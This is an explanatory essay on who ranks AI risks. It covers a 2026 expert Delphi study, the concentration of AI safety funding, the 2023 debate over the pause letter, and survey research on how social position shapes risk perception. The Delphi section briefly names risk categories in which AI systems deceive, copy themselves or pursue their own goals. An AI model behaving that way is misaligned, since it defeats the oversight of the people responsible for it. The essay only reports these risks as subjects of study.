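# Who Ranks AI Risks: Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Critiques

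## How AI risks are ranked, and the objection to who ranks them

An AI risk ranking orders the harms that artificial intelligence might cause by their severity, meaning how bad each would be if it happened, and their likelihood. Governments, companies, research institutes and charitable funders use these rankings to decide which harms get laws, money and researchers first. Critics object that a small, privileged group of technologists, researchers and funders, mostly in rich countries, produces the rankings. They argue that this group gives too little weight to affected communities, meaning people who bear the effects of AI systems without designing, funding or governing them.

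The dispute is mostly about which of two kinds of harm should rank higher. A tail risk is a harm that people judge improbable but catastrophic, such as human extinction caused by AI. A diffuse harm is spread over many people and events, and the usual examples are biased decisions about welfare or hiring. Many tail risks are also unprecedented, so there is no record of how often they happen to check estimates against. Diffuse harms leave records, although these are often poor.

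The critics draw on two ideas from philosophy. Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, for example by disbelieving them for bad reasons. A standpoint is a critical understanding of social relations that people reach by reflecting from a marginalized position.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, a series of anonymous rounds with feedback between them. The first round ran in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts received the group's ratings and unsigned comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

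The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from unfair discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied widely. For example, 163 people claimed expertise in lack of transparency and 34 in environmental harm.

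For each risk an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, and did so twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A rubric fixed what each level meant in ten areas of harm. Four of the ten, abridged, look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
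|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | Slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutional discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
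| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

The severity score is the average level, weighted by probability. Suppose an expert gives a risk a 5% chance of negligible harm, 15% of minor, 30% of substantial, 30% of severe and 20% of catastrophic harm. The score is then 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.45, which is about what the highest-ranked risks received. These were the top five:

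| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | The same, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or a failure. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

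The five are nearly tied, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth. If they are sorted by the chance of catastrophe instead, power centralization overtakes competitive dynamics. Level 3 covers at most 99 casualties and level 5 more than a million deaths, yet a percentage point of probability at level 5 adds only five-thirds as much to the score as one at level 3. A ranking by expected deaths would put far more weight on catastrophe, which counts against the charge that the study overweights it.

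The panel estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as summaries of what experts believe and do not claim that they match real frequencies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some volunteered, so they may worry more than their peers. Research on long-range forecasting has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths instead of one million, which explains part of the gap.

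The rubric has weaknesses of its own. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but a $50 billion loss then fit no level. They also doubt that harms at the same level are equally bad. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They suspect that experts using this scale can picture a security disaster more easily than a slow social or economic change, which would lower the ranking of diffuse harms for reasons unrelated to their size. Disagreement was widest over the probability of catastrophe, and several of the disputed risks have no historical record that could settle it.

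### Who sat on the panel

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 68% of them were men. Of the 211 in the study's table of regions, 79% were from Europe or North America. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. MIT's web page on the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a panel that included risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, university researchers and national policymakers.

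Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI lab, think tank, government AI agency or university, or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. Nearly all qualified through their work experience.

The panel also rated how exposed various groups are to each risk. It rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most exposed, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for almost every risk. The researchers use "affected stakeholders" to mean people affected by an AI system's decisions, whether or not they use it. Such people were not excluded from the panel, and panelists are themselves users and members of the public, but being affected did not qualify anyone to join. A claimant whose benefits an algorithm had wrongly stopped could not have joined on the basis of that experience alone.

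Saeri and colleagues say they chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical categories apart. That supports choosing specialists over forecasters, but it doesn't address whether some seats should have gone to people with direct experience of, say, automated welfare decisions. The researchers also point out that in aviation and medicine the public is the most exposed, while engineers and regulators bear the responsibility. One panelist wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". This is a plausible view of who should fix the problem, but who is well placed to judge how bad it is remains a separate question. The study's suggestions for future work include better representation of stakeholder groups.

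The ranking itself complicates the critics' case. A mostly Western and mostly male panel of professionals put power centralization fourth out of 24 risks, two hundredths of a point below first place. One would not expect this from a panel blind to injustice, since the definition of that risk includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. When the same experts chose their three greatest worries from the full list, 23.5% named power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Of the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, three were power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

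This does not refute the critics. The harms they mention most, discrimination and unequal performance across groups, are missing from the top five. Harms also score higher under the rubric if an expert can imagine them at civilizational scale, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have made a similar complaint about how researchers define existential risk. But this panel does not fit the simple story that privileged experts attend to rogue machines and overlook inequality.

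### The community and its money

Expert panels rank AI risks, but much of the ranking happens earlier, when researchers decide what to study and donors decide what to fund.

The best-known description of that process describes the field as it was in the early 2020s. Shazeda Ahmed, working with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, studied what they called the "AI safety epistemic community", a set of overlapping groups that shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas came from effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student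 might meet the ideas in a reading group, take career advice from the same circle, join an AI company, and then read and write the papers that the next students would discuss. Members took these ideas into industry, universities and policy organizations.

Ahmed and her colleagues called these practices mutually reinforcing, which matters when counting opinions. If fifty people formed their estimate of extinction risk by reading the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than fifty independent estimates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the researchers most worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens by building an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. The Delphi panel had a broader base. Of the panelists who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI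 companies.

Funding is much more concentrated. Manifund, a grant platform and one of the smaller funders, gives the fullest current figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It gave $409 million in 2025, roughly 70% of the listed funders' total. It expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, which the bulletin's detailed entry describes as money for catastrophic risks in general. The next largest expected totals for 2026 are $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, and about $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation.

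Several of these funders get their money from the same few people. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $63 million in grants, and both also put money into a newer pool called Lightcone Commons. A research group can depend heavily on one such source. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 in *Funders*, its public list of donations.

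Some of this funding has a risk ranking built into its eligibility rules. In September 2026 Coefficient invited people to found new organizations, offering from $200,000 to over $200 million, and it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal on wrongful welfare decisions would be excluded before anyone could compare it with the others. Donors may specialize, however, and Manifund's list omits what other foundations spend on discrimination or labour conditions.

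The funders' wealth also comes increasingly from AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic had listed by late November, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI. Some funders try to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that by default it donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity to keep its policy grants free of financial interest.

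### How the objection became public

The complaint reached a wide audience in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the request did not apply to other AI research or to systems already on the market. The letter cited, among other works, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models.

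In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a short notice from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, calls the harms "real and present" and traces them to people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It says regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

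Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She also raised social position: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter also cited, said it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

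The two sides disagreed about which harms should come first, but their lists of harms overlapped more than the tone of their exchange suggested. The letter warned of AI-generated propaganda, and its critics wanted some of the same safeguards.

In May Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, took the point further in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to warn about AI and had called Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker said she heard this as "Those aren't existential to me", and she attributed it to wealth. She also said that the people who had raised concrete concerns earliest were mostly women, particularly Black women and women of color, and that they seemed easy to ignore. In a passage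 from *Slate* that *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces, she argues that anyone who waits for a threat that reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to others do not matter until then.

Later that month Hinton, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement (Goudarzi, 2023). They asked the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement also ranks risks, because it places these three at the same level, but it gives no criteria for the ranking.

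Academic critics were meanwhile making a more measured version of the case. In July 2023, *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI rights at the White House. They observed that companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and that Britain had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce. They argued that the field's technical agenda could not answer the critical questions and that only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, could limit present and future dangers. They objected more to missing disciplines than to privilege. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, inclusion came up repeatedly at a Stanford workshop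 on the same theme, where Ahmed presented her account of the community.

Mike Solana, an executive at the investment firm Founders Fund, objected to the wider agenda. He told Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that putting human extinction and the diversity of generated images under one heading was a deliberate confusion of terms. His objection has some merit, since two harms can both deserve attention and still need different evidence. But anyone with a limited budget has to compare the two harms even if they have separate names.

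Many of the critics asked for different experts. An opinion article in Scientific American, for example, urged regulators to rely on "scholars and activists who practice peer review" rather than on reports from corporate labs. Giving a say to people whose only qualification is that an AI system has harmed them goes further and needs a separate argument.

### The argument in premises

Nobody in the 2023 exchange set the reasoning out in full. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

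1. A narrow and privileged group makes the influential rankings of AI risks.
2. People's social location, their position in relations of class, race, gender, nation and the like, affects how severe and how likely they judge such risks to be.
3. The rankers discount other people's testimony, or use categories that do not fit what those people have to report.
4. People in affected communities know things that bear on the ranking.

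The first premise is stronger when applied to funders than to experts. A handful of donors provide most of the field's philanthropic funding, and some of them exclude diffuse harms before making any comparison. The Delphi panel was narrow in region and profession, but its members came from 37 countries and few worked for frontier companies. "Privileged" also covers several kinds of advantage, and a junior researcher at a think tank has different ones from a billionaire donor.

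The evidence for the second premise is psychological research on group differences in risk perception, most of it about hazards other than AI. The third premise contains two separate wrongs. Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people are disadvantaged because shared concepts do not fit their experience, their group having had little part in making those concepts. A panel with no prejudice could still commit hermeneutical injustice if its 24 categories split one experience into pieces. For example, someone who loses a benefit to a faulty algorithm, cannot find out why and has nobody to appeal to might have to file the event under discrimination, lack of transparency and governance failure, because no single category covers all of it.

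The fourth premise claims an epistemic advantage, which means being better placed than others to know something about a given subject. The advantage is limited to that subject. For example, a benefits claimant may know that official error counts miss everyone who gave up on appealing. This knowledge helps in estimating the severity and likelihood of one diffuse harm, but by itself it doesn't help in assessing the risk from AI-designed pathogens.

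Writers who accept the four premises draw at least four conclusions from them, often without separating them.

The mildest conclusion to draw from the objection is that the ranking is less reliable than it looks. This follows fairly directly. If position shapes judgment, and the judges share a position and lack relevant knowledge, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. But this doesn't justify worrying less about the top-ranked risks, because an unreliable estimate of a catastrophic harm may be too low.

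Another conclusion is that people are wronged as knowers. It rests on the third premise and does not require the ranking to be mistaken. If a panel dismissed a witness out of prejudice but ranked the risks correctly by luck, the witness would still have grounds for complaint.

The fourth premise supports the claim that affected people should take part, since their knowledge would improve the result. The claim can also rest on the democratic principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in how society treats it, which requires none of the premises about knowledge. The two arguments lead to different institutions, because the first calls for people who know particular things and the second calls for representatives, whether or not they know more than the experts.

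The boldest conclusion, and the one that Mitchell's and Whittaker's remarks most suggest, is that the rankings place tail risks too high. This does not follow from the four premises. Suppose a panel gives a tail risk the score T and a diffuse harm the lower score D, but would give them T\* and D\* if it had all the relevant knowledge and no distortion. The panel's errors are T − T\* and D − D\*, and the true order is the reverse only when the first error exceeds the second by more than T − D. The premises give reason to expect errors, but they do not establish the errors' direction or size. For example, the same narrow panel might underrate a pandemic made with AI if its members picture it in countries with good hospitals.

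The fourth conclusion therefore needs a fifth premise, that the missing knowledge and the rankers' biases together make tail risks look worse, compared with diffuse harms, than they are. One version of this premise says only that the panel underrates diffuse harms. This version is easier to defend, because diffuse harms are what affected communities know most about. It may be enough for a donor dividing a fixed budget, but it changes nothing for a regulator asking whether a 10% chance of catastrophe is tolerable, because T stays the same.

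The stronger version is that the estimates of tail risk are themselves inflated. Mitchell and Whittaker both hint at a reason, that talk of future catastrophe serves the people who engage in it. This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief lacks support because what caused it does not track the truth. To work here, it has to show that the rankers' interests push in one direction, and they do not obviously do so. A company that sells AI may gain from seeming to hold enormous power, but it may equally lose if the public fears that its product could kill millions. Donors with fortunes in AI face the same mixed incentives.

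Better evidence of inflation is that superforecasters tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do. The explanation Saeri and colleagues consider is that people who choose to work on a danger, or volunteer for a survey about it, worry about it more than others do. But this selection by profession could affect a panel of any class, race or nationality. Superforecasters are also chosen for their record of prediction, which is a different qualification from being affected by the risks.

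## Whether social position changes judgments of risk

The second premise of the critics' argument is that people's social position affects how severe and how likely they judge risks to be. The best evidence comes from American research on older hazards such as pollution and nuclear power, in which psychologists found that white men, on average, rate such hazards as less dangerous than everyone else does. This is known as the "white male effect". It supports the premise but fits awkwardly with the critics' suggestion that privileged technologists see too much danger in AI catastrophes, since the privileged men in those studies saw less danger than other people did.

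### The white male effect

For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz interviewed 1,512 English-speaking Americans by telephone between November 1992 and January 1993. Each person rated the risk that 25 hazards posed to the American public, on a four-point scale from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk". The hazards included smoking, pesticides in food, nuclear waste and air travel. Of the people who gave their race or ethnicity, 1,275 identified as white and 214 as Black, Hispanic, Asian or American Indian.

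White men gave significantly lower risk ratings than white women and nonwhite women on all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than nonwhite men on 20 of them. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. This counts against biological explanations of the gap between the sexes, since a biological gap should also appear among nonwhite people. Income and education didn't explain the pattern either. Controlling for these, along with age, political orientation and several other variables, reduced the standardized coefficient for being a white man only from 0.33 to 0.31.

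Many white men gave ratings much like everyone else's. To find out who was responsible for the low average, Flynn and his colleagues started with the white man who had the lowest score and kept adding the next lowest, until the white men left over had the same average as the rest of the sample. This took 246 of the 616 white men. The researchers then compared the attitudes of these 246 with those of all 1,243 other respondents:

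| Attitude or characteristic | 246 low-rating white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Think future generations can take care of themselves when today's technologies put them at risk | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| Accept that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
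| Reject giving residents the authority to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |

Later papers often attribute the effect to about 30% of white men, although 246 out of 616 is 40%. The procedure is also almost certain to produce such a subgroup, because when one group has a lower average than another, removing enough of its lowest scorers will normally close the gap. "Everyone else" included 124 women and nonwhite men whose scores fell in the same low range as the subgroup's. The attitudes in the table may therefore be typical of people who see little risk in general, whatever their race or sex.

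Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others returned to the question in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). They surveyed 1,204 adults by telephone in 1997 and 1998, with extra interviews among Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. White men again gave the lowest ratings and nonwhite women often gave the highest, but the researchers concluded that the difference between white men and others was more complex than they had first thought. For certain risks, for example, Asian men's ratings were close to white men's. The 1994 survey could hardly have detected this, because it included only 15 Asian respondents and grouped them with all other nonwhite respondents.

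### Vulnerability or identity

Flynn and his colleagues suggested that white men may find the world less dangerous because they run so much of it and profit from it. Women and nonwhite men have less power over hazardous technologies, gain less from them and are more exposed to the damage. The researchers said their data could not fully test this idea, but answers to one of their survey questions give it some support. About 65% of nonwhite respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with 45% of white respondents. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) surveyed 1,192 people to examine the idea directly and found that those who felt vulnerable, or who saw environmental injustice around them, rated risks higher.

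The evidence fits poorly with the simpler explanation that people who worry more know less about science. Female physical scientists rate nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues do, and a gap between the sexes exists even among specialists in risk assessment.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought that group identity explained the pattern better than vulnerability. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, built on a theory by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that people judge dangers in line with the kind of society they favour. Kahan's team surveyed 1,844 American adults by telephone in the summer of 2004 and placed each of them on two scales. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical and measured how far a person accepted differences of rank and traditional roles. The other ran from solidarist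 to individualist, where solidarists want society to look after its members and individualists expect people to fend for themselves. Respondents also rated the danger from nuclear power, global warming and pollution. These were the average levels of concern, with higher numbers meaning more worry:

| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
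|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Among egalitarian solidarists, neither race nor sex made a significant difference. Among hierarchical individualists the gaps were wide, and this group contained 49% of the white men but only 8% of the Black men. When the researchers added a single variable for hierarchical white men to their statistical model, the general difference between men and women disappeared. Some groups were small, however. Eight percent of 153 Black men is about a dozen people, so the figure of 3.21 is very weak evidence.

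In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) gave the name "identity-protective cognition" to the tendency to accept or dismiss claims of danger in whichever way protects the standing of one's own group. For example, a man whose standing depends on industry has a motive to doubt that industry poisons rivers, because the claim is also a criticism of people like him.

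Kahan's team expected the same mechanism in other groups. They predicted that women with hierarchical views would be especially ready to believe that abortion is medically dangerous, because they see its availability as a slight to motherhood. They also predicted that hierarchical and individualistic people would worry more that gun control would leave them defenceless than that guns would kill them. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2012), Kahan added that hierarchical, individualistic white men can be expected to believe that high taxes on business harm society. These men therefore seem fearless in general only when a researcher's list of hazards includes things like pesticides and omits things like taxes.

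The vulnerability and identity explanations can both be partly right. Satterfield and colleagues found that feelings of vulnerability mattered, but race and sex still predicted the ratings after accounting for those feelings. The two explanations have different consequences for the dispute about AI. If people worry more because they have been hurt more, their worry may reflect information that a panel of professionals lacks, which would support the critics' fourth premise. If people worry in order to protect their group, the finding casts doubt on everyone's judgment, including the critics'.

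The explanations also have different implications for who should sit on a panel. Kahan's results suggest that replacing some of the men on a panel with women who share their outlook would change its ratings little. Getting a different answer on pollution would require recruiting people with different political values, and few institutions choose experts on that basis.

### What surveys about AI have found

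Women are more wary of AI than men are. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, and 68% of women and 58% of men said it was advancing too quickly. In Britain, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in April 2026 and found that 44% of women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity and 18% agreed.

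To find out why women are more skeptical of AI than men, Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and her colleagues asked about 3,000 Americans and Canadians whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. In answers from November 2023, women averaged 4.87 on a ten-point scale and men 4.38, NDTV reports. The researchers also asked people to choose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, to measure their general willingness to take risks. Part of the gap came from women's greater caution and part from their greater exposure to harms such as losing a job, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026). When the researchers described a use of AI that was certain to create jobs, men and women supported it about equally.

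That result fits the vulnerability explanation fairly well, but it concerns jobs, and someone who dislikes an uncertain effect on employment may not also fear extinction.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) uses British survey data from 9,172 people to examine how worry affects the use of AI tools. In 2023 and 2024, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes, and the gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Stephany and Duszynski think women's lower use, which many researchers attribute to a lack of skill or confidence, may be a reasonable response to real harms, and they object to treating men's lower concern as the standard for everyone.

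The gap between experts and the public is larger than the gap between the sexes. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, all surveyed in 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, and only 17% of the public agreed. The experts also had more to gain, or thought so. Three quarters of them expected AI to benefit them personally, and a quarter of the public did. This is what one would expect if Flynn and his colleagues were right that people see less risk in what they control and profit from. But the distance between the two groups depended heavily on the harm:

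| Extremely or very concerned about | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

On bias, the harm that critics most often accuse technologists of neglecting, the two groups gave the same answer.

Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. McClain and colleagues describe the gap as wider among experts, which is true in percentage points, but in both groups men were a little under twice as likely as women to be optimistic. Experts' views also differed by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.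 Too few Black or Hispanic experts answered for the researchers to report results by race, so the survey cannot show whether there is a white male effect among AI experts.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, came closer to the critics' question because they asked about tail risks and diffuse harms in the same survey. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom were also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about possible AI developments in the next ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated the developments' risk at 19 on average and the public rated it at 35. When judging whether a development was good overall, the experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave benefits about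 twice as much.

The German public thought it more likely than the experts did that "AI will destroy humanity" and that people would lose control of AI. The experts thought it more likely that AI would "prefer certain groups of people". The experts were AI researchers, and 93 of the 119 were men. The study's researchers recruited some of them through their own contacts, and some reported only basic knowledge of AI, so the sample may not represent the profession. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that technical privilege by itself makes people overrate the risk of extinction.

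Two American polls suggest that ordinary people also take extinction seriously. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters considered it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI among their two most important issues. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, as were nearly the same share (43%) of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. In Jain's poll, the public differed from the AI safety community less on how likely extinction is than on how much priority it deserves. A ranking by severity and likelihood won't capture that difference, since people may care less about a danger that feels remote or that they think nobody can prevent.

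Political identity doesn't predict how risky people find AI in the way it did for pollution. Conservatives were overrepresented among the white men who saw little danger in the 1994 hazards. But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI, while men again saw less than women. Patterns in how people judged older hazards may not hold for a new technology.

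There is less evidence comparing countries, and it counts against the simplest version of the vulnerability explanation, in which having less power always makes people see more danger. In June 2025, half of American adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's research. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which people in richer countries mostly expressed worry, while those in Brazil, India and Nigeria showed more enthusiasm. People in poorer countries may expect larger gains from AI, or may have met fewer of its failures so far. We can also learn little from a national average about the people whom AI systems have harmed, and another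 large cross-cultural study found that individual differences shaped views of AI more than culture did.

### Low ratings then, high ratings now

Together, the surveys support the second premise. Judgments of risk vary with sex, race, political outlook, profession and country. But the conclusion that the rankings place tail risks too high also depends on whether privilege raises or lowers the ratings.

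White men were less likely than other people to call any of the 25 hazards a high risk, a pattern known as the white male effect. The gap was widest for suntanning, stress, nuclear power plants, nuclear waste, alcohol and ozone depletion, a mixture of everyday harms and potential disasters. Suppose a panel of white men gave a tail risk a score of 3.5 and a diffuse harm 3.3, and both scores were 0.4 too low. Correcting them to 3.9 and 3.7 would not change the order. If anything, the older research suggests that a privileged panel underestimates both kinds of risk.

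The low-rating white men also had little in common with the people the critics describe. Nearly two thirds of them thought that future generations could take care of themselves, which is close to the opposite of longtermism. They did resemble those people in their trust in engineers and their reluctance to let residents or voters decide. These attitudes are relevant to who should take part in decisions about AI, but we can't tell from them which harms such people would put first.

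Identity-protective cognition could explain the pattern the critics describe, but it could also explain the opposite. An engineer may feel accused by the claim that his product discriminates against Black applicants, and flattered by the claim that it might become powerful enough to end civilization. He would then dismiss the first danger and accept the second, as the critics suppose. But he may instead hear the claim that his life's work could kill everyone as a grave accusation, and dismiss that danger. To find out which reaction is more common, someone would have to measure technologists' outlooks and then ask them about both kinds of harm. The German survey does part of this, and its results lean against the critics.

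Self-selection explains very high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe better than privilege does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 50.5%. In a 2023 survey that asked published AI researchers a similar question, the average was 16.2%. The medians were even further apart, at roughly 50% and 5%. Differences in wording and two more years of AI progress explain some of the gap, but the 2026 paper also cites the audience's decision to attend. Both groups are privileged by most measures, so privilege can hardly account for a tenfold difference between their medians.

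Recruiting women or people from the Global South to help rank the risks would do little to reduce self-selection if the organizers still drew them from people already alarmed enough to work on AI risk.

### Why a gap does not show who is wrong

When two groups disagree about a danger and mean the same thing by their answers, at least one is mistaken, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Some early researchers who studied the gap assumed that women and nonwhite people needed correcting, and looked for what made them unusually afraid. Flynn and his colleagues asked instead why white men were unusually calm. Either way, finding out who is mistaken requires a standard outside the two groups, such as a count of deaths.

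For some of the 25 hazards, evidence shows whose ratings were more accurate. Smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, so the 44% of white men who did not call it a high risk clearly underestimated the danger. The list also included computer screens, which some people in the early 1990s suspected of causing illness but which turned out to be essentially harmless. White men gave lower ratings to both hazards, so the same disposition made them less accurate than others about smoking and more accurate about screens.

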